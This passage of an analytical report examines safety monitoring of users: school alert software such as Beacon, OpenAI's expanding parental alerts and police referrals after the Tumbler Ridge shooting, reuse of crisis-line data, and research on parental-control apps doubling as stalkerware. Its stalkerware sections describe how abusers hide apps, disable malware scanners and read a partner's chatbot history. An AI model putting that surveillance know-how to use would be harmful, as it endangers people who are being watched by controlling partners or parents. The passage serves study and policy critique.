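The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The study measures suicide across whole counties, but Beacon covers only students at schools that use it, and can respond only to what they do on school accounts or devices. If half of a county's young people attended such schools and the software had no effect on the other half, the suicide rate among those it covered would have to fall by 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. AJMC (2026) reports research that links the national 988 crisis line with an 11% reduction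 in youth suicides. A school alert service could conceivably do better than a hotline, but it would be surprising if its effect were several times as large.

Beacon may still have an effect. The preprint describes its causal inferences as limited, but the result is a good reason to run a stronger test. Researchers could check whether adult suicides also fell in the Beacon counties. If they did, something other than school software probably contributed to the decline. Researchers could also compare districts that adopted Beacon early with those that adopted it a year or two later, since both groups wanted it. Better still, a large district that could not afford to start everywhere at once could choose the first schools by lottery. Because suicide is so rare, the trial would need either many districts or a more common outcome, such as emergency visits for self-harm.

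It is unclear whether the study was independent of GoGuardian. Neither the abstract nor GoGuardian's (2025) announcement identifies a funder, and the announcement doesn't name the researchers. A footnote in the announcement begins "We analyzed", which could mean that GoGuardian's staff did the work or that someone adapted the phrase from the abstract, where it also appears. The researchers would also have needed to know which counties had used Beacon continuously, and the obvious source is GoGuardian's customer records.

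The company acknowledges that the researchers drew no causal conclusion, but says the findings "strongly suggest" that tools like Beacon may play a meaningful role in suicide prevention. It also advertises an estimate that Beacon has prevented physical harm to 18,623 students since March 2020. To support that number, the company would have to know what would have happened to each student without an alert, which a log of alerts can't show.

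### What schools did not count

Owasso's officials told Bryan and Lurye that they believe the software has saved lives but don't track whether it works. In the 2023–24 school year, the district received close to 1,000 alerts, including 281 about suicide and 168 about harassment. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. A federal investigation later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Those families had already told the district about the problem, so the failure was in how it responded.

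Vendors don't disclose their rates of false alerts, according to the AP story on MarketBeat, so the public learns them only if a school keeps its own count. A 2022 Senate investigation of four leading companies found that they had not checked whether their products were adding to bias. The companies responded with anecdotes and testimonials. Outsiders often have to go to court even to learn what a district monitors. The students in Lawrence did so, and the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, is suing a district in Texas.

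The evidence that these systems sometimes help is credible, but it consists of individual cases and one weak comparison of counties. The evidence that they make errors is stronger, though the best figure comes from a single district. Many teachers know of a case in which an alert led to discipline or police contact, but nobody can say what proportion of alerts lead to either.

Districts could answer much of this from records they already hold. For each alert, a school could note whether a counsellor saw the student, how soon, and whether a suspension or a call to the police followed. A few months later, it could check whether the student was still getting help. To estimate how many crises the software missed, the school could count the students it knows attempted suicide or went to hospital without ever having set off an alert. That count would be incomplete, since families don't tell schools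 about every crisis, and the work would take some of the counsellors' scarce time.

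## How do safety monitors come to serve other purposes?

Vendors sell school monitoring software as a way to prevent suicide, but its alerts have also led to suspensions and arrests. This is mission creep, which academic writers more often call function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore "contestable".

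"Proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so the definition leaves open who decides that. A "transformative" change looks like more of the same but is a change in kind. If Lena's chatbot began to report her to the police as a possible danger to others, it might use the same software, but she would have gone from patient to suspect. A "contestable" change calls for a debate, which the operator might win.

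An operator can expand a safety monitor in four ways: by adding triggers, sending reports to new recipients, covering new people, or using the stored data for new purposes. Little of this needs to happen in secret. OpenAI announced most of its extensions in public posts, but their combined reach is easy to miss.

### New triggers

When OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, they covered acute distress. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, the company extended them in July 2026 to cases where it had deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. It added alerts about eating disorders in August. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, at the end of October, OpenAI was working on another alert for when it pauses a teenager's account because of repeated talk about violence.

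Like the original alerts, the eating disorder alerts aim to protect the teenager. The violence alerts also protect other people from the teenager. There is a decent case for them. Vidhya Ramalingam runs Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence and advised OpenAI. She argues that telling a parent gives the family a chance to step in early. Telling a parent is also much gentler than telling the police.

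The planned alert about paused accounts has a lower threshold, though. OpenAI deactivates an account when it decides the user has broken its rules, but it may pause one after ChatGPT has automatically ended several chats that showed signs of a fixation on violence. If Lena's drama class moves on to *Macbeth*, ChatGPT could plausibly end a few of her chats about the play for that reason.

### New recipients: the police and Tumbler Ridge

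On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a staff member at a local school, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. It had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for referral, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

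OpenAI set that threshold high, at an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to SeekYourSounds, the company said it tries not to over-enforce because a police visit can itself be distressing.

Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had loosened its criteria and can now refer a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the attacker's account under these criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed.

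O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", and Global News could not get OpenAI to say exactly when they took effect. If they took effect before the attack, OpenAI had not applied them to an account it had already banned. The Conversation's *OpenAI's safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in March to a retroactive review of previously flagged accounts. OpenAI will therefore judge some people's old chats by criteria that did not exist when they wrote them.

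OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria have found more people who are dangerous or just more who are angry.

The better of the two invented monitors for suicidal crises, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, was right in 55% of its alerts. Suppose a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity screens a million users for violence, and only 10 of them are planning an attack. It would flag 8 of the 10 and about 1,000 harmless users, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. If reviewers then dismissed 95% of the false alerts and confirmed 90% of the real ones, the police would hear about 7 people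 who were planning violence and 50 who were not. OpenAI's investigators may do far better, but the new criteria no longer require a target, a method and a date, which are the details that separate a plan from a rant.

Critics object more to who makes the decision than to any particular referral. The Conversation's article calls the pledges "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger", because OpenAI still decides alone and by its own standards. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that making chatbot companies liable for reporting private conversations would encourage them to watch everyone more closely. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he draws a comparison with email, saying that few people would want Google to monitor emails and report on them.

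### New people: from teenagers to adults at work

Protections for children tend to reach adults eventually. OpenAI followed its parental alerts with Trusted Contact, and Meta's planned contact with emergency services covers users of any age. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from signals such as when they are active and what they discuss, and moves those it thinks are under 18 into the teen version of ChatGPT. Adults it misjudges can confirm their age through an outside verification company, but this requires handing over more data. The system also misses people. When testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, none of the accounts switched to the teen version over many days.

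At work, the employer who introduces a monitor also controls the pay of the people it monitors. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which an employer may later use to track attendance. Employers could also repurpose software that reads moods. In 2020, Microsoft applied for a patent on a system that would score meetings using, among other things, participants' body language and facial expressions. The application suggests that Microsoft thought the idea worth protecting, but doesn't show that it sells such a system. European law bans most emotion inference at work but makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, so whether a tool is legal depends a great deal on what the employer calls it.

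Employers who offer a wellbeing app may promise that managers see only team averages. That protects less than it appears to. Suppose a team of five has an average stress score of 0.40. One member goes on leave, and the average for the other four is 0.30. If their scores have not changed, anyone can work out the absent colleague's score:

$$5 \times 0.40 - 4 \times 0.30 = 0.80$$

The manager now knows who was struggling, even though the app has never shown an individual score. The manager can use that knowledge to lighten the person's workload or to deny them a promotion.

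### New uses of stored data

The American helpline Crisis Text Line gave Loris.ai anonymised conversations with people in severe distress, and the company used them to develop software for customer service work such as dealing with complaints. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the software helps agents understand the sentiment in a customer's messages.

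The helpline ended the arrangement after public criticism in early 2022. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* also said that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020 and that the helpline had asked Loris to delete the data it held. The statement does not mention any models that Loris had already trained on the conversations. danah boyd, a founding board member who had supported the sharing, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had concluded it was wrong.

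Trujillo (2025), writing for Crisis Text Line, explains that the helpline hoped to spread its de-escalation methods more widely and perhaps earn revenue for its nonprofit work, and that it did not gain financially. Removing names protected texters from exposure but gave them no say in how their words were used, and few people in a crisis will study the terms of service first.

Companies can develop emotion reading for profit separately from safety tools. In May 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked document that Facebook had written for an advertiser about its ability to identify when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not let advertisers target people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data. Later that year, it began a wider rollout of software that looks for suicidal thoughts in users' posts. No public evidence shows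 that data passed from one project to the other. But the company could draw similar inferences about the same teenagers for either purpose, and users had no way to check which purpose those inferences served.

Governments can also ask for stored conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Requests for other data rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests from 10 to 28. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 earlier requests for content. Most of these requests probably had nothing to do with distress, and some of the rise must reflect a growing number of users. Still, an operator that records who was suicidal, and when, has information that a prosecutor or a divorce lawyer may want. A buyer may want it too, as the bidding for Character.AI's chat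 logs showed.

### Why monitors spread

Safety monitors come to serve other purposes partly because the data already exist. Once software reads every chat for signs of suicide, checking for violence too may take little more than a new classifier or a few lines of instructions. Koops connects function creep with reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their aims to suit the tools they have, as when a company considers monitoring for something because its software can detect it.

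Companies blamed for not alerting the police also come under pressure to use safety monitors for other purposes. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026, alleging that a warning to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers earlier suits that blame the company's global affairs team for the decision. OpenAI denies those claims.

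All these suits depend on OpenAI having flagged the account. A company that had never monitored it would have had much less to answer for. An operator can reduce the risk of such suits by monitoring less or reporting more, and after eight deaths no company could easily defend monitoring less. A company that misses an attack faces lawsuits and a summons from a minister, whereas an unnecessary police visit frightens someone who may never learn which company sent the officers.

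Each extension also looks small by itself. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless users, and its operator adds four triggers with the same error rate. If the errors are independent, the monitor now flags 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, of harmless users. Among a million harmless users, that is about 5,000 people instead of 1,000. The operator can reach this fivefold increase by approving four reasonable additions, without anyone having proposed the total.

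### When an extension is justified

Some extensions are clearly worthwhile. Eating disorders can kill, and parents whose child was starving herself would want OpenAI's monitor to cover them, even if that was not its original purpose. Kornweitz argues that these systems normally take on new purposes because their makers build them to be repurposed, and that calling this an exception hides the question of who set the original purpose. As an example of good repurposing, he describes researchers who took an algorithm that scored patients' health risks, added information about race that it had never used, and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. A strict ban on new uses would have prevented that study, and it would also prevent most audits of distress monitors, since users did not write their chats for auditors.

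Koops proposes that operators regularly assess their systems and, where the function has changed, argue openly that the change fits the system's purpose. That is sensible, but an operator can nearly always make such an argument, especially when the stated purpose is as broad as "safety". A stricter test would treat each extension as a new product and allow it only if it protects someone from serious harm, the operator has shown how accurate the monitor is at the new task, and people knew about the new use before they wrote the words it applies to.

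| Extension | Protects someone from serious harm? | Accuracy shown? | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about eating disorders | Yes, the teenager | No | Yes, OpenAI announced it |
| Alerts about violence bans | Possibly, other people and the teenager | No | Yes, OpenAI announced it |
| Looser criteria for police referrals | Possibly, other people | No, only a total | Apparently not at first |
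| Review of old flagged accounts | Possibly, other people | No | No |
| Crisis conversations used for customer service | No | Beside the point | Only through the terms of service |

The customer service use fails the first question, however accurate it is. The eating disorder alerts need only evidence that they work, which OpenAI could publish. Police referrals are harder to judge. Their possible benefit is enormous, so it would be unreasonable to stop them until the statistics are perfect, but a wrong referral does more damage than a wrong alert to a parent. The review of old accounts might find another attacker, but it should have a higher threshold than the review of new chats, because the users had no warning and a threat from a year ago is less likely to be imminent.

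### Limits that could hold

The most familiar limit is a purpose clause. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. Kornweitz notes that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the principle in the name of national security. A narrow clause such as "to tell a parent about a risk of suicide" works better than a broad one such as "to keep our community safe", which rules out almost nothing.

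Some legal scholars want to build a system's purpose into its software, so that it stops and waits for a human decision whenever a use may be incompatible with that purpose. Kornweitz objects that stopping can also hurt the people who depend on the system. In a distress monitor, a pause could delay an alert about someone in danger. The idea suits exports and searches of old records, where an hour's delay rarely matters.

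Deletion is the firmest limit on reuse, since no one can sell, subpoena or reinterpret a record that is gone. If Lena's company had erased the alert once her father confirmed that she was writing a monologue, it could not resurface in five years. But families who sue over a missed crisis need the chat history, and auditors need unflagged conversations to find crises the monitor missed. One compromise is to delete the text and name quickly after a false alert and keep only a count. Deletion also has to cover models trained on the data, or the new use can continue without the records.

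An operator could instead store distress records separately from the data it uses for advertising, training and product design, let only a few people open them, and log each time someone does. This would guard against casual reuse by other teams. But management could still change the rules, and a court could still order the operator to hand over records from either store, so someone outside the operator needs to read the log.

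Asking for consent before each new use would have settled the Loris case. The helpline could have asked texters a few days later, when they were calmer, whether a customer service company could learn from their conversation. Many would have refused, which is a good reason to ask. If the user is a teenager, the operator would need to ask both the teenager and the parent, because the parent is often the one who receives the information.

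Consent cannot govern referrals to the police, because someone planning an attack will not agree to be referred. Public reporting therefore has to provide some of the oversight. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and what it calls relevant data. The most useful number would be how many of its referrals led the police to someone who was planning violence. Some police forces may refuse to tell OpenAI what they found, but it could at least publish how often it asked.

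## What do studies of parental-control apps and stalkerware show about misuse?

OpenAI had to change its criteria before it could refer more users to the police, but someone who buys a monitoring app can change its purpose without asking anybody, by putting it on a wife's phone instead of a child's. Researchers have studied this kind of misuse mostly with apps that copy messages and track locations, rather than apps that infer moods, but their work is still a useful guide to what a controlling parent or partner could do with an emotional monitor.

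### Forty apps compared

Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025), in *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, compared 20 sideloaded parental-control apps with 20 from Google Play, the official Android app store. To find the sideloaded apps, they searched Google for 15 phrases a parent might use and went through 900 results. They found 44 Android apps that were not on Google Play and kept the 20 with the most popular websites. Eleven of these had no free version, so the team paid €23 to €60 for each.

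The researchers first inspected each app's code without running it. They then installed the app and used the phone as its owner might for about half an hour while recording what the app sent over the network. They also read the privacy policies word by word and checked the web addresses each app used against indicators of compromise, which are lists of addresses linked to stalkerware. Their main list came from TinyCheck, a free detection tool that women's shelters use.

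| | Sideloaded apps (20) | Google Play apps (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of permissions requested | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Average number that Android classes as dangerous | 21 | 11.8 |
| Apps that disguised their name | 17 | 0 |
| Apps with no feature specific to parenting | 5 | 0 |
| Apps with a privacy policy that covered the app | 10 | 19 |
| Apps without standard encryption | 3 | 0 |
| Apps that matched stalkerware indicators | 8 | 3 |
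| Average number of trackers | 1.8 | 4.2 |

A "dangerous" permission gives an app access to something sensitive, such as the phone's location or its text messages. Most of the sideloaded apps also had names and icons that made them look like part of the phone's own software, which Google Play forbids. Seventeen came with instructions to switch off Android's built-in malware scanner. A parent who follows those instructions leaves the child's phone open to other malicious software.

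Twelve of the sideloaded apps advertised that they could monitor dating apps such as Tinder and Hinge, whose users must be at least 18. This doesn't prove that the vendors intended them for monitoring partners, because a parent may worry about a 15-year-old who lied about her age to join Tinder. But five of the 20 had no time limits, content filters or other features that only a parent would want. Only sideloaded apps offered to record keystrokes or the screen, or to switch on the camera remotely. One took a photo with the front camera every time someone unlocked the phone.

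Of the three apps that failed to encrypt data properly, two sent sensitive data as plain text and the third used its own encryption scheme, which earlier research had shown to be weak. The team could read the traffic of only 16 of the 20 sideloaded apps, so the true number may be higher.

None of the privacy policies let the monitored person control their own data. Only the account holder could exercise any rights a policy mentioned, even after the child had grown up. Maier and colleagues sent their findings to all 20 vendors of sideloaded apps before publication. Two replied, and the team knows of no changes that followed.

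### Store apps and the case of Bark

The store apps did worse on trackers, pieces of code that report to outside companies on matters such as crashes and how people use the app. A child with a store app may therefore be safer from a hostile relative but more exposed to analytics firms. (There are exceptions. The sideloaded app mSpy sent the phone's location to one such firm.)

In *Angel or Devil?* (2020), Feal, Calciati and colleagues had already found serious faults in store apps. They studied 46 parental-control apps with more than 20 million installations in total. Of these apps, 72% shared data with third parties that their privacy policies did not mention, 34% sent personal information without appropriate consent, and 11% sent personal data unencrypted. European security centres had recommended some of the apps with such faults. In their 2024 tests, Maier and colleagues found no unencrypted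 data from store apps. The difference may reflect real improvement or only a different choice of apps.

Stalkerware indicators don't clearly separate the two groups either. One of the three matching store apps is Life360, a family location-sharing app with over 100 million downloads. The paper's text instead names four matching store apps, and only Life360 appears under the same name in both sets. A second list, from the activist group Echap, flags 16 of the 20 sideloaded apps instead of 8. Neither TinyCheck nor Echap explains its criteria in detail, so the percentage of apps counted as stalkerware, 40% or 80%, reflects the choice of list as much as the apps themselves.

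The number of permissions an app requests doesn't reliably distinguish flagged apps from the others. In the app-by-app figures, the eight flagged sideloaded apps requested an average of 23 dangerous permissions, and the other twelve sideloaded apps averaged 19. One flagged store app requested only five, tied for the fewest among all 40 apps.

Bark is the app in the study most like a protective monitoring agent, because it scans children's messages for warning signs and sends parents a report. It left Google Play because of the store's rules on monitoring children's text messages. Bark tells customers that those rules leave families exposed to danger, and that leaving the store frees it to develop new features. Yet it did not disguise itself, and TinyCheck did not flag it. It requested 14 dangerous permissions, and six of the store apps requested more. An app can therefore be sideloaded without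 being stalkerware. But the store's rules no longer apply to Bark, so families depend on the company to keep the app visible.

Sixteen sideloaded apps and 15 store apps were hard to remove because they used a permission that blocks normal uninstalling. A user can withdraw the permission first, but many people, especially children, don't know that. Google's rules make a monitoring app visible, but that doesn't mean the monitored person can remove it.

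### The same apps on a partner's phone

Maier and colleagues tested what apps can do but did not study who uses them. The standard work on misuse by partners is *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), in which Chatterjee and colleagues set out the idea of the dual-use app. They searched app stores as an abuser might, and showed that existing anti-spyware tools did not flag dual-use apps as a threat. Many of the sideloaded apps they examined were sold for monitoring children.

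Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, repeated the search in 15 languages over 47 days in 2020, with phrases such as "track wife's location". They collected 51,868 apps and estimated that 3,988 were dual-use, extrapolating from 854 they identified by hand. That is about 8% of the apps found by searches worded like an abuser's, not 8% of the whole store.

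Google blocked 80% of the English search phrases that referred openly to spying on a partner, but none of the equivalent phrases in six other languages. It had done better at removing apps. About 83% of the 2,473 dual-use apps that researchers had found with English searches in 2018 were gone. Almansoori and colleagues suggest that Google's policy against stalkerware may partly explain why their own English searches found fewer such apps. But they date the policy to August 2020, and their search ended in June, so something else must have reduced the number before then.

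The researchers found that a dual-use app behaves the same way whether a mother or a jealous husband is using it. Testing the software can't tell the two apart, so the team had to identify the apps from what their developers advertised. Of their findings, this one poses the main difficulty for anyone who wants to police these apps, and a monitor that reads emotions would present the same problem.

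Many abusers don't need a special app. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) studied five online forums where people discussed how to watch a partner, three of them about suspected infidelity. Besides using spyware, abusers get into their partners' accounts or trick them into revealing information. *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), a study with 89 participants, concludes that many of the attacks are technically simple. The abuser often uses the same screens and menus as any other user. For example, someone who knows his girlfriend's passcode can open her chatbot and read what she told it.

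### How vendors adapt to the rules

Since October 2020, Google Play has required monitoring apps to show a permanent notification, explain what data they collect and obtain consent, and has forbidden them to hide. In *Catch Me If You Scan*, Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings studied the effect of such rules by examining 82 versions of apps from four stalkerware brands, released between 2012 and 2025.

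Developers who sold outside the store largely ignored the rules and kept building for older versions of Android, which gave them more freedom. Developers in the store tended to comply only superficially. Some made the required notification hard to understand. Others put a harmless-looking app in the store and offered a more powerful one on their own website. One brand that wasn't in the store changed its name to something that sounded like a parenting product. Vijay and colleagues conclude that the rules mostly move abusive functions elsewhere instead of eliminating them.

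Their sample may make the rules look weaker than they are. They chose the four brands partly because these had been active recently, so a developer who gave up after 2020 was unlikely to be included. Still, stalkerware has not gone away. The security company Kaspersky counted 31,031 victims among users of its own products in 2023, more than the year before. Its competitor Avast reported that encounters with mobile stalkerware rose by 239% between 2020 and 2023. Both companies sell protection against stalkerware, and better detection would also raise these numbers.

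### Leaks

Vendors that collect other people's private data have often failed to protect it. SC Media's *Widespread data breach hits mSpy* reports that in May 2024 hackers stole records, some dating back to 2014, from the customer support system of the spyware vendor mSpy. According to Have I Been Pwned's *mSpy (2024) Data Breach*, 318 gigabytes of data containing 2.4 million email addresses appeared online that June. Most of it was requests for help installing the spyware on someone's device, and the attachments included photos of credit cards and nude selfies.

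Many of those addresses must belong to customers rather than the people they were watching. Other leaks exposed the monitored people directly. Maier and colleagues mention a 2018 hack of two stalkerware companies that revealed private texts, some between spouses and some apparently written by children about problems at school. *No Privacy Among Spies*, an analysis of 14 leading Android spyware apps, found that some vendors sent sensitive data unencrypted or stored it in the cloud with little or no protection.

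The American vendor pcTattletale secretly took screenshots of the phones it monitored. Malwarebytes reported in 2021 that the vendor stored the screenshots carelessly, according to the security company's *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026). The vendor later closed after a data breach.

These failures matter more when a monitor infers emotions. A teenager can't cancel a leaked record of the months when she was suicidal, as she could a credit card. The leaked inference may also be wrong, which leaves strangers with a false statement about her mental health that she has never seen.

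### Few prosecutions and one lasting ban

In 2014, US prosecutors indicted the makers of StealthGenie, a spyware app. Maier and colleagues cite research suggesting that other vendors then stopped advertising to people with "cheating partners" and turned to parents and employers. If so, the case changed how vendors marketed their apps more than what the apps did, and made it harder for parents to tell real parental-control apps from spyware marketed to families.

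In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers in the US, accused SpyFone of selling apps that let buyers secretly monitor someone's photos, messages, web history and location. The FTC's order, which became final that December, banned the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It also required them to delete the data they had collected illegally and notify the owners of monitored devices. The notices matter because the people who were watched would otherwise have had no part in the case.

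Zuckerman later asked the FTC to lift or weaken the ban. In December 2025, after receiving 27 comments, the agency voted 2–0 to refuse. It cited his failure to comply with the original order, including alleged failures to protect sensitive information in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner’s Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025). The National Network to End Domestic Violence reports in *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* (2025) that the agency repeatedly cited the network's submission, so outside groups had some influence on the decision.

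The FTC's ban on SpyFone remains in force, but it applies to only one company and one man. The FTC had faulted SpyFone for making buyers disable security protections on the phones they monitored. In tests three years after the complaint, Maier and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 sideloaded apps gave buyers similar instructions.

Criminal cases are even rarer. Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* covers the April 2026 sentencing of Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale. He had marketed the product for monitoring children and employees, but also posted a YouTube video recommending it for use on a spouse suspected of dishonesty. "You put it on their Android phone, they won't be able to see it," he said. He pleaded guilty to one count and was fined $5,000, which one or two hundred sales would cover at the prices Maier and colleagues paid for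 their apps. He got no prison time beyond the one day he had served, though CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* adds that the judge also imposed supervised release.

Federal investigators had looked into more than 100 stalkerware companies since June 2021, and Fleming was the first maker convicted in the US since 2014. Convictions may be rare partly because the offence requires that the seller knew people would use the product primarily for secret interception. Fleming's video made that easy to show. It would be much harder to prove against a vendor who sold the same code but talked only about keeping children safe.

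Europe has so far offered little more protection. Maier and colleagues tested the apps in Austria, where the GDPR applies, and found many potential violations but no apparent legal consequences.

### What a mood report would add

These studies concern messages, locations and accounts. Applying them to emotional monitoring is an inference, but a small one, because the person with access to the phone and a motive for misuse is the same in both cases.

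A man who tracks his partner's location has to work out what her movements mean, and reading all her messages takes time. A mood report would save him that effort. It could show him when she was at her lowest and easiest to pressure. If she grew anxious over several weeks for no reason he knew of, or became calmer whenever he was away, he might suspect that she was planning to leave. Leaving depends on keeping the plan from him, and the report could reveal it even if she never wrote about it.

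A man who wants to convince a family court or a woman's relatives that she is unstable could show them an alert from a well-known company, even if the alert is mistaken. Few of them would ask how often such alerts are correct.

A more accurate monitor would not solve this. In the earlier example, the better of two monitors watched a million users and raised about 2,200 alerts, of which 1,200 were real. Suppose that 5% of recipients (an invented figure) would use an alert to punish or control the person it concerns. About 110 alerts would reach such people, 60 of them real. A perfect monitor would raise 1,500 alerts, all real, and 75 would reach such people, so abusers would receive fewer alerts but more true ones. The share could also be well above 5% among the real cases, because living with an abuser causes distress.

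### Trusted Contact with a controlling partner

OpenAI's Trusted Contact would be a poor tool for this kind of abuser. It notifies an adult chosen by the user, and only after reviewers find a serious concern about suicide. The contact can't lower that threshold or ask for a weekly summary, so a partner who wanted to track the user's moods might wait years for one message.

The weak point is the nomination. A controlling partner can insist that the user nominate him or, if he knows her passcode, may be able to enter his own name and accept the invitation on his own phone. Either would look like an ordinary nomination to OpenAI. If she later removes him, he may notice if he inspects her phone.

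From the message, he also learns that there is a conversation worth reading. Leaving out the transcript protects her if the contact lives across town, but does very little if he can pick up her phone. This fits the finding in *A Stalker's Paradise* that abusers often use ordinary screens and menus. For many users, the chat history is probably a greater danger than the alert, and it would exist even without Trusted Contact.

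OpenAI could reduce the risk by adding a question to the warning that the user gets before an alert. It could ask her whether it is safe to tell this person, and let her name someone else or stop the message. Some people in real danger would stop it for other reasons, so some useful alerts would be lost. But the user can already remove the contact whenever she likes, so the question would only remind her of a power she already has, at the moment she needs it.

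### Linked accounts with a controlling parent

Parent-linked accounts are more exposed to a controlling adult. A 14-year-old whose father stands over her while she accepts the link in ChatGPT has little choice, and if she ends it later, OpenAI notifies him. A caring parent needs that notice because a teenager who unlinks may be in trouble, but it also alerts a controlling parent when a teenager tries to escape that control.

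The Youth AI Safety Institute's test character Amara has a father who had threatened her life, so sending him an alert could put her in danger. Neither a company nor a classifier that reads only her chats can reliably tell him from a kind father, but Amara could tell them he is dangerous if somebody asked. The safer design would let a teenager say privately that home is not safe, and would then send the alert to another adult, such as a school counsellor, or to a specialist helpline. Some teenagers would use this to keep harmless secrets from harmless parents, but a trained person receiving the alert could deal with that more easily than Amara could deal with her father.

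Maier and colleagues cite the argument that when separated parents share custody, consent from one is not enough, because an app on the child's phone can also monitor the other parent. For example, a father who reads his daughter's messages may learn where her mother now lives. None of the 40 apps had a way to check that both parents agreed. Alerts that leave out the conversation largely avoid this problem, which is a good reason to leave it out even when a worried parent wants more detail.

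It also matters whether the person claiming to be a parent is one. Without OpenAI's identity check, an adult could pose as the parent of someone else's child or of a partner.

### Safeguards

Maier and colleagues recommend a permanent icon while monitoring is active, periodic reminders, and a dashboard where the monitored person can see what the app is doing. Seventeen of the 20 store apps had safeguards of this kind, so they are practical. The sideloaded apps had almost no such safeguards, and those that asked for consent relied on whatever the buyer typed in.

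Reminders are more useful than a consent form. An abuser who sets up the phone can agree to everything on the first day, but to hide the reminders he would have to be holding the phone each time one appeared. An emotional monitor's reminder should name the recipient as well as mention that monitoring is on. A woman who sees only "Your messages are being checked for safety" would not learn that the information goes to her ex-husband.

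She should also see every report that the recipient sees, preferably first. Trusted Contact already comes close to this with its warning. Apart from the protection against secret use, it gives her a chance to correct a mistake. (Whether open monitoring does a teenager any good when the parent means well is a separate question.)

It is harder to agree on whether monitoring apps should be easy to remove. Vendors of sideloaded apps point out that children learn to uninstall the ordinary ones, and the parent of a nine-year-old can reasonably want an app that the child can't quickly delete. Adults, however, should be able to remove any monitor at once. For teenagers, OpenAI's rule on unlinking is a workable compromise if the parent is safe. Removal has risks even for adults, because the person watching may notice that the reports have stopped, so a help page should suggest talking to a domestic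 violence service before removing anything.

The leaks are a reason to collect less data. An operator that only needs to send an alert in a crisis doesn't need to keep a daily mood score, and if no score is kept, a partner can't demand it and a hacker can't publish it. Maier and colleagues also want children to gain control of their data when they reach adulthood, which none of the policies provided for.

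All of this assumes an operator that wants to prevent misuse, and many vendors of sideloaded apps evidently don't. Some protections in the phone's operating system apply to every app, wherever it came from. Since Android 13, for example, Google has made it harder for sideloaded apps to get the permission that lets them read the screen. But anyone holding the phone can still grant that permission by hand, and the abuser is usually the one holding it when the app is installed.

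## Does monitoring by a well-meaning parent protect a teenager?

Most parents who monitor a teenager mean well. About 80% of British parents use at least one form of parental control, according to a report that Maier and colleagues cite. Psychologists have studied ordinary monitoring for decades, mainly to learn whether it keeps teenagers away from drugs and crime. Teenagers whose parents know more about their lives tend to get into less trouble. But most of what those parents know comes from the teenagers themselves, and there is no good evidence yet that a chatbot's alerts can substitute for what teenagers tell their parents.

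### How parents find out

Early studies measured monitoring by how much parents knew, typically about where a teenager went at night or after school. Cambridge University Press' *Parenting* (2024) points out that the questions didn't cover whether parents made rules about these things.

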